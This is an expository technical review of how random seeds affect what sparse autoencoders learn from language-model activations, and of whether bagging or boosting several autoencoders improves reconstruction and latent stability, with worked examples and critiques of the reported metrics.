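# Ensembles and Consensus across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds

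## What a sparse autoencoder learns and why the random seed matters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, in the hope of breaking that activity into parts a person can interpret. As the language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. SAE studies mostly use two kinds of activation: the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and the output of a layer's MLP (its feedforward block), which is added to that total.

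Single entries in these vectors are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is based on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) connected the method with the field's old ambition to list all of a model's features and use that list to guarantee, for instance, that the model will not deceive.

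A complete list assumes that there is only one list to find. One way to test this is to train the SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and compare the results. The two runs only partly agree. Researchers have since tried combining several runs, but it is still unclear whether the directions that recur across runs are more faithful to the network, or more useful, than the rest, or whether they are only the ones that fire most often.

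### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Write x for an activation. The encoder turns x into a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(E x + e)

x̂ = D z + b

E and D are matrices, e and b are vectors of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Row i of E is that latent's encoder vector, which fixes how strongly the latent responds to a given activation. Column i of D is its decoder vector, d_i, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Written out, the second equation is a weighted sum:

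x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_n d_n + b

The full set of decoder vectors is called the dictionary. It holds far more vectors than the activation has dimensions, often 16 or 32 times as many. Many papers call a latent a "feature", but others reserve that word for the concept the latent may represent.

Training has to lower the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active, and the main SAE variants differ in how they enforce the second part. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the older recipe as their baseline. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is

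‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z_1| + … + |z_n|)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The goal is to limit L0, the average number of latents active on one token, but a count has no useful gradient, so training penalises L1 instead. The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of active latents. Suppose the value z of a single latent with a unit-length decoder vector should be 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so the latent's value is too small for any positive λ.

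TopK SAEs replace the L1 penalty with a σ that keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that this gives better reconstructions than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity. Much of the work on seeds uses TopK.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed the JumpReLU variant in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each latent its own threshold θ. Entries below θ become zero and entries above it pass through unchanged, which removes weak responses without shrinking strong ones. The penalty is on L0 itself. Because this count does not change smoothly as the threshold moves, training uses an approximate gradient that is non-zero only in a narrow window around θ. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK at every sparsity level tested.

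The seed matters because each of these losses has many local optima. Gradient descent starts from random vectors, and different starts can lead to different optima. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the field should make consistency between runs a standard test, adapts a theorem from the older literature on dictionary learning that gives conditions under which the solution is unique. The theorem assumes that every activation is a combination of exactly k dictionary vectors, that the reconstruction is perfect, that no two different k-sparse codes give the same output, and that the data cover enough combinations. Under these assumptions, any two solutions are the same dictionary up to the order and scale of the vectors. Real SAEs leave some error, and nobody knows the right k or dictionary size for a language model, so the theorem gives reason to hope that runs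 will agree but doesn't guarantee it.

### Matching the latents of two runs

Reordering an SAE's latents, with the rows of E and the columns of D moved together, leaves its output unchanged, so latent 17 in one run has no special relation to latent 17 in another. Comparing runs therefore has to start with pairing their latents. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In most studies, a pair counts as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7.

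There are two common rules for matching latents between two SAEs. The stricter rule pairs each latent in the first SAE with a different latent in the second, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. The looser rule matches each latent to its nearest counterpart, even if another latent has the same one.

A small case shows how they come apart. Let run A have the decoder vectors a1 = (1, 0, 0), a2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a3 = (0, 0, 1), and let run B have the three axes, b1 = (1, 0, 0), b2 = (0, 1, 0) and b3 = (0, 0, 1). All six have length one, so the cosines are plain dot products:

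| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best one-to-one pairing is a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3, for a total of 2.6. Pairing a2 with b1 instead would leave a1 unmatched and reduce the total to 1.8. The cosine of a2 and b2 is only 0.6, so two of the three latents have a match under the stricter rule. Under the looser rule, a2 matches b1 at 0.8, so all three have a match. The looser rule's result also depends on which run you start from. Starting from run B, the nearest counterpart of b2 is a2 at 0.6, so again only two of the three have a match.

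The looser rule is too lenient here, because b1 is an exact copy of a1 and nothing in run B does what a2 does. But if run A had split one broad direction into two narrow ones, the stricter rule would count a loss even though the runs differed mostly in how finely they divided that direction.

The choice of rule has made little difference in practice. When Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both rules on the same SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 97.8% of the latents that matched under at least one rule matched under both. The looser rule also takes much less compute, and it suits the measure they build on it, the reappearance rate, which is the share of other runs in which a given latent has a match.

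The choice of statistic computed from the cosines matters more. In the toy case, the average cosine of the one-to-one pairs is 0.87, the share of latents above the threshold is 67%, and the mean best-match cosine, which averages over each latent's nearest counterpart, is 0.93. Song and colleagues use a version of the first statistic that ignores sign, borrowed from work on independent component analysis, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. That result and a finding that two runs share less than half of their latents can both be true of the same pair of dictionaries, even though they sound contradictory.

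Both rules also compare only directions, but *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) argues that the cosine of two decoder vectors does not show whether removing one latent changes the model in the same way as removing the other.

### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose (2026) made seed dependence a topic with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They mainly studied the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, training TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on its output over 8 billion tokens. They also trained SAEs on GPT-2, SmolLM and Llama 3 8B. Within each comparison, the runs saw the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Sharing the data order probably increases the overlap between seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), whose runs in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability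 in Sparse Autoencoders* also share a data order, think it likely that this makes seeds easier to match.

Paulo and Belrose used a strict rule to decide which latents are shared. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Two findings support this threshold. The pairs fall into two groups, one of close matches and one of pairs with little similarity, and an earlier blog post from EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, reports that a cutoff of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the latents on which the two pairings disagree.

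By this measure, the two Pythia runs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The blog post had reported 53% for the Pythia layer under a looser wording of the rule, which gives some idea of how much these percentages depend on the definition.

Llama is a bigger model and its SAE had more latents, so either difference could explain the drop from 42% to 30%. The sweeps on Pythia changed one thing at a time. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with a larger k. It also fell with more latents, over the sizes that Paulo and Belrose tried, which is evidence against the hope that scale will make runs agree. If small dictionaries disagreed only because each run had room for a different part of a fixed set of features, bigger dictionaries should have agreed more.

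The overlap between seeds also depended on the SAE's architecture. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of latents recur between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose trained several architectures on GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They suggest that the TopK function may be the cause, because it jumps when one latent displaces another among the top k, which may worsen the problem of many local optima.

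Song and colleagues found the reverse order on synthetic data with 16 true directions in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK recovered the true dictionary with an average cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for ReLU, and its runs matched one another about as well as they matched the true dictionary. But those TopK SAEs had exactly the right number of latents and the right k. The two results are compatible if TopK is very reliable when its settings fit the data and less reliable otherwise, though neither experiment tests that directly. The GPT-2 result doesn't justify going back to ReLU, because ReLU SAEs reconstruct worse even though their runs agree more.

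Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia with up to nine seeds and found that, with all nine, about 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are few to extrapolate from, but a sizeable group of latents does seem to be specific to one run.

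Many latents found in only one run are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, read 40 examples of text that activate a latent and write a short explanation. The same model then used the explanation to guess which of 200 new passages, half of them active, would activate the latent. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but many of those found in only one run also scored well. One of them fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on stray characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

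Firing frequency was less clearly related to whether a latent recurred across runs. The latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often tended to have none. But a significant number of latents without counterparts fired more often than latents with counterparts in every run, and firing frequency seemed to fall as the average cosine similarity between counterparts rose.

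### Three uses for several runs

If each run learns something that the others miss, training several and keeping only one discards useful information. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) uses two methods from classical machine learning to combine the runs. Bagging trains SAEs separately from different seeds and averages their reconstructions. Because each reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors, averaging J SAEs is equivalent to using one larger SAE that contains all of their latents, with every activation divided by J. Boosting trains the SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by those before it, and adds up their outputs.

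Both methods keep every latent, whether or not it recurs across runs. The remaining use of multiple runs is to filter latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the runs, remove near-duplicates, and build a dictionary from the latents that several runs recovered. This has a precedent in consensus methods for independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. Analysts repeat the calculation from many starting points and keep the components that cluster together.

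Filtering features by recurrence across seeds makes sense only if recurrence is a sign of quality. People often call this quality faithfulness, and they use the word in at least three senses.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful if its reconstruction is close to the original activation. The usual measure of faithfulness is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

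Some researchers judge an SAE by its effect on the model's output. They replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The result depends heavily on the scale used. When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On a more forgiving scale, where deleting the activation scores zero, the same SAE scored 98.2%. Researchers can also test a single latent by removing its contribution and measuring what changes.

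An SAE is faithful in the third and most ambitious sense if its latents are the real components from which the activations are built. Nobody knows the real components for a language model, so researchers make artificial data out of known directions and check how many of them an SAE finds. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE architectures this way, and three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions while explaining around 71% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a larger and more realistic artificial benchmark, report the same disconnect between reconstruction and the quality of the latents.

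Recurrence across seeds may be evidence for the third of these, though it is not the same as any of them. Some early support comes from Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained pairs of SAEs on data with known features and found a correlation of 0.625 between how closely a latent resembled its counterpart in the other SAE and how closely it resembled a true feature. The relationship is loose, accounting for about two fifths of the variation. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, hold that recurrence alone does not validate what a latent means.

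Another possible reason some latents recur across seeds is that they fire often. A direction that is active on many tokens contributes to the loss on many tokens, so training pushes every run towards it from any starting weights. A rare direction has a weaker effect on training, and whether a run finds it may depend on whether a latent happened to start nearby. If frequency fully explained recurrence, counting how often a latent fires would predict recurrence as well as a dozen extra training runs would, and filtering a dictionary for agreement across seeds would only select common features. Song and colleagues do find that frequent latents are more consistent, but Paulo and Belrose's data include high-frequency latents with no match in other seeds, which are hard to explain by frequency alone. Lim and colleagues accordingly use firing frequency as the baseline that any better predictor of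 recurrence has to beat.

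## Bagging: averaging autoencoders trained from different seeds

The simplest way to use several runs is to average their outputs. Gadgil and colleagues (ICML 2026) call their version naive bagging.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a standard way to improve predictive models by training each one on its own random resample of the data and averaging their predictions. Naive bagging leaves out the resampling, so all the SAEs train on the same activations and differ only in their starting weights. Gadgil and colleagues chose this to isolate the effect of initialisation, and because resampling SAE training sets of millions or billions of activations would, they argue, take too much memory and storage. Naive bagging can only average out differences that come from the seed, so any error that the training data cause in every run remains in the average.

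### The average is one larger SAE

Number the SAEs from 1 to J and write the reconstruction of the j-th as

x̂_j = D_j z_j + b_j

The ensemble's reconstruction is the mean of these:

x̂ = (1/J)(D_1 z_1 + … + D_J z_J) + (1/J)(b_1 + … + b_J)

Now put the J dictionaries side by side in one wide matrix, D = [D_1 D_2 … D_J]. Divide all the latent values by J and stack them in one long vector, z = (z_1/J, z_2/J, …, z_J/J). Call the mean of the offsets b. Multiplying D by z gives back the first half of the sum, so

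x̂ = D z + b

This is the decoder equation of a single SAE with J times as many latents. For example, eight SAEs with 16,384 latents each become one dictionary of 131,072 latents. The same derivation works for any weighted sum of SAEs, including boosting, where every weight is 1. Gadgil and colleagues put the weights into the latent values so that the decoder vectors keep length one and can still be interpreted as directions.

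The combined SAE differs slightly from a single SAE of the same size trained from scratch. With TopK, for instance, the combined SAE keeps the k largest values within each of its J blocks, whereas the single SAE would pick from all its latents at once.

A small case shows what the division by J does. Suppose two runs have both learned the direction d1, but only the first has learned d2 and only the second has learned d3. On some token the first run's reconstruction is 4d1 + 2d2 and the second run's is 4d1 + 2d3. Their average is

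(4d1 + 2d2 + 4d1 + 2d3) / 2 = 4d1 + d2 + d3

The average keeps the shared direction at full strength and the other two at half. With eight runs, a direction that only one of them learned would keep an eighth of its strength. Bagging therefore gives more weight to directions that more runs learn, although it never compares two latents or discards one.

### Which part of the error falls

Whether that vote brings the reconstruction closer to the activation depends on what kind of error the runs make. Fix one activation x and one training set, so that only the seed is left to chance. Let 𝔼 stand for an average over seeds, and let μ be the mean reconstruction, 𝔼x̂_j. The expected error of the ensemble then splits into two parts:

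𝔼‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + 𝔼‖x̂ − μ‖²

This follows from writing x − x̂ as (x − μ) + (μ − x̂), squaring it, and taking the expectation over seeds. The cross term 2(x − μ)·𝔼(μ − x̂) is zero because x̂ equals μ on average, which leaves the two terms above. The first is the bias, the error that would remain even after averaging over every possible seed. The second is the variance, which measures how widely reconstructions scatter around their mean.

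Averaging does not change the bias, because the mean of J reconstructions has the same expected value μ as one reconstruction, but it divides the variance by J. The ensemble's deviation x̂ − μ is the sum of the J separate deviations x̂_j − μ, divided by J. Squaring the sum gives J squared deviations plus products of deviations from different runs. Those products are zero on average, because runs with different seeds are independent once the training set is fixed. If one SAE has variance V, the ensemble's variance is therefore J × V / J² = V/J.

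If the bias is 6 and the variance is 4, one SAE has an expected error of 10. Averaging two SAEs lowers it to 8, and averaging eight lowers it to 6.5. No number of SAEs can bring the error below 6.

Gadgil and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes as J goes to infinity. They note that the proof requires the training set to be fixed, since the runs would otherwise depend on one another through their shared data. They also concede that a theorem about reconstruction error serves mainly as motivation, and that a result about recovering interpretable features would be more useful.

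### The experiments

The tests of bagging and boosting use the same three language models, each with a different type of SAE. GELU-1L is a tiny single-layer model, Pythia-160M is the small open model that Paulo and Belrose also studied, and Gemma 2-2B is a smaller relative of the Gemma model on which Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU.

| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
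| Parameters | 3.1 million | 162 million | 2.1 billion |
| Layer (residual stream) | 1 of 1 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 26 |
| Entries in an activation | 512 | 768 | 2,304 |
| SAE type | ReLU with L1 | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Latents in one SAE | 16,384 | 16,128 | 16,128 |
| L0 of one SAE | about 380 | 128 | about 950 |

Gadgil and colleagues trained each SAE on 800 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text, with copyrighted parts removed, and tested it on another 7 million. They chose the base SAE's settings so that its explained variance was as close as possible to 90%. Each ensemble combined eight SAEs with these settings, and they repeated the whole experiment five times.

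The SAE type changes along with the model, so either could cause a difference between two columns. The L0 values, calculated from the share of latents active on a token in the first version of the paper, are also high. On Gemma, the SAE uses about 950 directions to describe an activation with 2,304 entries.

| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, base SAE | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.920 |
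| Explained variance, eight bagged | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.974 |
| Mean squared error, base SAE | 41.7 | 33.0 | 716.7 |
| Mean squared error, eight bagged | 35.1 | 24.7 | 234.1 |
| Connectivity, base SAE | 0.307 | 0.912 | 0.768 |
| Connectivity, eight bagged | 0.307 | 0.912 | 0.769 |
| Mean best-match cosine, base SAE | 0.705 | 0.677 | 0.581 |
| Mean best-match cosine, eight bagged | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.633 |

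Bagging improved reconstruction on all three models, slightly on the first two and a great deal on Gemma. Some improvement was expected because the squared error of an average can never exceed the average squared error of its members, so the size of the gain is more informative than the fact that there was one.

The theory lets us estimate bias (B) and variance (V) from the two error rows, which Gadgil and colleagues don't do. A single SAE has error B + V and an average of eight has error B + V/8, so the difference is seven eighths of V. On GELU-1L the difference is 6.5, which gives a variance of about 7.5 and a bias of about 34.2. The same calculation gives a variance of 9.4 and a bias of 23.5 on Pythia-160M, and a variance of 551 and a bias of 165 on Gemma. Variance therefore makes up about 18% of a single SAE's error on GELU-1L, 29% on Pythia-160M and 77% on Gemma.

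This explains why bagging helped Gemma so much more. It also limits what more runs could add. Averaging eight SAEs removes seven eighths of the variance for any model, so on GELU-1L even unlimited seeds would only lower the error from 35.1 to about 34.2. Part of the bias there may come from the L1 penalty, which shrinks latent values in every run, so averaging can't restore them. It is less clear why the Gemma SAEs vary so much. About 950 latents are active on each token, many of them presumably weak, so there may be more small contributions that vary with the seed.

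The variances also look small beside the activations. V is about 2% of the activations' total variance on GELU-1L, 3% on Pythia-160M and 6% on Gemma, with the total estimated roughly from the errors and the explained variance. Two runs can thus learn dictionaries that differ in a large share of their latents and still produce nearly the same reconstruction. They differ mostly in how they divide an activation among directions, and much less in what the directions add up to. Reconstruction error alone is therefore little help in deciding which run's latents are right.

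### Duplicates and active latents

A bagged dictionary contains a direction once for every run that learned it. The first version of the paper measures this repetition with "diversity", the number of latents whose absolute cosine similarity with every other latent in the dictionary is at most 0.7. Almost every latent in a single SAE meets this criterion. In the bagged ensembles, about 53,000 of 131,072 latents met it on GELU-1L, 50,000 of 129,024 on Pythia-160M and 59,000 of 129,024 on Gemma, so between 54% and 61% of the latents had a near-duplicate in the ensemble.

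The dictionary must contain more distinct directions than the diversity count, because a direction that all eight runs learned appears eight times and none of the copies is counted. The most reproducible directions therefore add nothing to diversity.

The remaining 39 to 46% have no close counterpart in any of the other seven SAEs, or in their own. This is close to the 35% that Paulo and Belrose found with nine seeds, even though they studied MLP outputs and used a stricter rule for what counts as shared.

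Duplicate latents make a bagged dictionary awkward to use. If all eight runs have learned a concept, switching it off requires finding and removing eight latents, each with an eighth of the usual value. Missing a few leaves part of the concept in place.

Averaging also increases L0, the number of latents active on a token, about eightfold. L0 rises from about 380 to 3,000 on GELU-1L, from 128 to 1,024 on Pythia-160M and from about 950 to 7,600 on Gemma. Gadgil and colleagues report relative sparsity, the share of latents that are active, which stays the same because the total number of latents also grows eightfold.

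All three totals exceed the number of entries in the activation. A set of 2,304 independent directions can represent any Gemma activation exactly, so a description that uses 7,600 is hard to call sparse in a way that helps a reader. Many of the active latents are copies, so there are fewer different things to interpret than the total, but bagging doesn't merge the copies.

Connectivity didn't change either. Gadgil and colleagues compute it as one minus the share of latent pairs that are active together on at least one test token. A high score therefore means that few pairs ever fire together, although they describe it as a sign that many latents can combine. On GELU-1L, 69% of pairs fired together at least once, compared with only 9% on Pythia-160M.

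Bagging doesn't change the connectivity score because all eight SAEs process the same tokens. A latent fires together with latents from another run about as often as with latents from its own, so the larger dictionary has the same proportion of pairs that fire together. Connectivity would change if the added latents were active on different tokens from the original ones.

### Against one SAE of the same size

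A bagged ensemble has eight times as many latents as the base SAE, so some of its advantage might come from size alone. The ICML version of the paper therefore adds a harder baseline, the expanded SAE, a single SAE trained from scratch with as many latents as the whole ensemble.

Bagging reconstructs worse than the expanded SAE on GELU-1L and Pythia-160M and better on Gemma. Gadgil and colleagues state in their abstract that ensembles in general improve reconstruction over this baseline, but for bagging this is true only on Gemma, one of the three models.

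Even that comparison isn't like for like, because Gadgil and colleagues matched the expanded SAE's L0 to boosting's rather than bagging's. They consider boosting's L0 more representative, since the duplicates in a bagged ensemble raise its L0 without adding new directions. They also found it impractical to train an expanded SAE with as many active latents as bagging has, even with a very small sparsity coefficient.

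The mismatch matters more for some models than for others. Applying the first version's relative sparsities to boosting gives an L0 of about 800 on GELU-1L, 1,024 on Pythia-160M and 2,700 on Gemma.

| Approximate L0 | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight bagged SAEs | 3,000 | 1,024 | 7,600 |
| Target for the expanded SAE | 800 | 1,024 | 2,700 |

On Pythia-160M, eight TopK SAEs with k = 128 have 1,024 active latents whether they are averaged or summed. Because the totals match, this is the cleanest of the three comparisons, and bagging performs worse in it. Bagging also performs worse on GELU-1L, even with almost four times as many active latents as the other method. It performs better only on Gemma, where it has nearly three times as many.

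The first argument for the lower L0 is also weaker than it seems. Copies of a direction add no new direction, but they lower the error because each run estimates the direction and its strength a little differently, and averaging cancels some of the differences. Bagging gets its gain from these extra active latents. The Gemma result holds for someone who only wants an accurate reconstruction, regardless of L0, but it doesn't show that averaging reconstructs more accurately than one large SAE with the same number of active latents.

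On Pythia-160M, the expanded SAE reconstructed the activations more closely, but the model predicted the next token slightly better from the bagged reconstruction. On a scale of faithfulness to the model's output, where deleting the activation scores zero and leaving it untouched scores one, bagging scored 0.983 and the expanded SAE 0.978. On Gemma, bagging scored 0.9997 and the expanded SAE 0.978.

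Bagging takes more computation than training an expanded SAE. On one H100 GPU, the bagged ensemble took 24 hours to train for GELU-1L and 89 hours for Gemma, while the expanded SAE took 19 and 60. But the ensemble's members can be trained in parallel, so eight GPUs can train the Gemma ensemble in about 11 hours, the same time as one base SAE.

### Does bagging make latents more stable?

The last two rows of the results table matter most for whether recurrence means anything. Bagging raised the mean best-match cosine, which Gadgil and colleagues call stability, by 0.04 to 0.05 on every model, and they count this improvement among the benefits of ensembling. The definition of the measure gives reason to doubt that benefit, though the argument that follows is inferred from the formula and is not a finding of the paper.

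Gadgil and colleagues adapted the measure from one that Paulo and Belrose describe for two SAEs. The adapted version takes each latent's maximum over all the other repeats of the experiment together:

stability of repeat s = average over latents i of the highest cosine between d_i and any decoder vector in any repeat other than s

There are five repeats. Each repeat of the base SAE is a single SAE, so a latent's best match can come from any of four others. Each repeat of the bagged ensemble contains eight SAEs, so the best match can come from any of the 32 SAEs in the other four repeats.

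Bagging copies the decoder vectors of eight ordinary SAEs into one matrix without changing their directions. If researchers compared each of these latents with four other SAEs, as they did for the base SAE, the expected score would equal the base SAE's. The whole increase must therefore come from the larger pool, because a maximum over more candidates can only stay the same or rise.

The effect is largest for latents that seldom recur. Suppose a latent has a reappearance rate of 5%, so that one other run in twenty contains a match. The chance that at least one of four runs contains a match is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 32 runs it is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. For other rates:

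| Reappearance rate | Match in at least one of 4 SAEs | Match in at least one of 32 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 28% |
| 5% | 19% | 81% |
| 20% | 59% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other runs. A latent at that limit would have a match four times out of five under the bagged version of the measure, which would raise the average even though the latent is no more reproducible.

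One could check this without training anything new by scoring each bagged latent against only four SAEs, one from each of the other repeats, and seeing whether the gain disappears.

The gain is smaller than one might expect given how much the larger pool helps. With 32 other SAEs to search, the average best match on Gemma was 0.633, below the usual threshold of 0.7. The average doesn't show how many latents fell below the threshold, but many must have had no close match in any of the 32. This supports Paulo and Belrose's view that some latents stay specific to one run however many seeds one adds.

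The comparison with the expanded SAE is more informative because it holds the number of candidate vectors fixed. Each latent of the expanded SAE is also matched against the latents in four other repeats, and each repeat has as many latents as a bagged ensemble. Gadgil and colleagues report that ensembles are more stable than this baseline too, and a larger pool of vectors can't explain that difference.

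Two other differences could explain the result. The bagged pool comes from 32 separate training runs and the expanded pool from four, so an uncommon latent has more chances to appear in the bagged pool. The expanded SAE is also harder to reproduce. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds falls as the number of latents and k increase, and on Pythia-160M both are eight times as large in the expanded SAE. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

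If a dictionary can hold about 130,000 latents and the aim is for most of its directions to reappear when somebody repeats the procedure, eight small SAEs are a better choice than one large one. Some of that advantage comes from repeated directions, since eight identical copies of a perfectly reproducible SAE would score 1 on this measure while containing no more directions than one copy.

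## Boosting: training each autoencoder on what the last one missed

Bagging does not reduce the bias of a single SAE, and it fills the dictionary with near-copies. Boosting addresses both problems by giving each SAE a different target. Gadgil and colleagues train the first SAE on the activations, subtract its reconstruction from each activation, and train a second SAE on the remainder. They repeat this until they have eight SAEs. The ensemble's output is the sum of the eight reconstructions.

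Write r_1 = x for the activation and x̂_j for the output of SAE j when its input is r_j. Then

r_{j+1} = r_j − x̂_j

x̂ = x̂_1 + x̂_2 + … + x̂_J

SAE j starts from random weights and trains on r_j with the usual loss, while the earlier SAEs stay fixed. Every round uses the same sparsity settings.

Suppose an activation is (4, 2, 1), whose squared length is 21. The first SAE activates one latent, with direction (1, 0, 0) and value 3.5, and the second SAE activates one with direction (0, 1, 0) and value 2.

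| | Input | Output | Remainder | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | (4, 2, 1) | (3.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 2, 1) | 5.25 |
| Round 2 | (0.5, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1.25 |

The two outputs add up to (3.5, 2, 0), and a third SAE would train on remainders like (0.5, 0, 1). The remainder from the first SAE mixes two kinds of error. That SAE missed the second and third directions entirely, and it found the first direction but gave it too small a value.

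Training must be sequential because the data for round j don't exist until the earlier SAEs are finished. Inference is also sequential because each encoder takes the previous remainder as its input. The Gemma ensemble took five days and five hours to train on one H100 GPU. Extra GPUs can't shorten this by training the rounds in parallel, as they can for bagging. A forward pass over ten batches took 1.6 seconds for boosting, 1.4 for bagging and 0.3 for the expanded SAE, a difference that Gadgil and colleagues consider negligible in practice.

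The boosted decoder is still one wide dictionary, but a latent's value in round five depends on all four SAEs before it. If you switch off an early latent and rerun the later rounds, its contribution stays in the remainder, and a later SAE may reconstruct it.

### A bound on the bias

Gadgil and colleagues prove that the bias stays bounded as the number of rounds grows. They assume that the average bias on the training activations eventually falls to some constant ε_I or below. They also assume that the bias on a new activation exceeds this average by at most another constant, ε_G. It follows immediately that

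bias on a new activation ≤ ε_I + ε_G

This result is weak because its first assumption is nearly the same as its conclusion. The proof also doesn't limit the size of either constant, so the bound could be higher than the first SAE's own error. Gadgil and colleagues call the result "not surprising" given its assumptions, but value it for showing two ways boosting can fail. New activations may differ from the training data, or the sparsity constraint may be too strict for later SAEs to fit the remainder.

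They show that the training loss falls with each round. This is expected because a new SAE could output zero and leave the error unchanged, so a well-trained one should not increase the training error.

### Results against the expanded SAE

| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, expanded SAE | 0.946 | 0.987 | 0.948 |
| Explained variance, eight boosted | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
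| Mean squared error, expanded SAE | 17.9 | 4.4 | 472.3 |
| Mean squared error, eight boosted | 12.5 | 0.8 | 46.5 |
| Mean best-match cosine, expanded SAE | 0.372 | 0.204 | 0.268 |
| Mean best-match cosine, eight boosted | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.583 |

Boosting reconstructs better on all three models, with about a tenth of the expanded SAE's error on Gemma. Its errors are also well below the estimated bias, which is the lowest error bagging can reach.

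The explained variances near 1 are less impressive than they look because boosting, like bagging, activates more latents per token than the activation has dimensions. The comparison with the expanded SAE is more informative because its L0 target was the same.

The expanded SAE may be a weak baseline, though. Boosting used the 800 million training tokens in eight separate runs, while the expanded SAE used them in only one. An SAE with eight times the parameters needs about 3.5 times as many samples, according to a scaling rule that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take from Gao and colleagues.

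The expanded SAE's low stability on Pythia also looks like a training problem. Each of its latents has about 516,000 candidate matches in the other repeats. If these were all random directions in 768 dimensions, geometry alone would give the best match an average cosine of about 0.17. The measured 0.204 is only slightly higher, so many of the latents may have stayed close to their random starting directions. If so, boosting's advantage partly reflects how hard it is to train one very wide SAE on this budget. That is still a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that the boosted latents are more faithful to the network.

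### How far the larger pool raises boosting's stability

Boosting's mean best-match cosine is only 0.002 to 0.003 higher than the base SAE's, and boosting has the same larger pool that inflated bagging's score (32 SAEs instead of four).

The first round of a boosted ensemble is an ordinary base SAE, so its latents should score at least as high as the base average. Latents from later rounds would then average no more than about 0.71, 0.68 and 0.58, even with the larger pool. If the larger pool raised boosting's scores as much as it raised bagging's, boosting would score about 0.67, 0.63 and 0.53 against four SAEs, clearly below the base SAE. The true inflation is probably smaller, because most of the 32 SAEs were trained on remainders from which earlier rounds had already removed the easiest directions, which makes them less likely to contain a copy of any given latent. Scoring each latent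 only against SAEs from the same round would remove this uncertainty.

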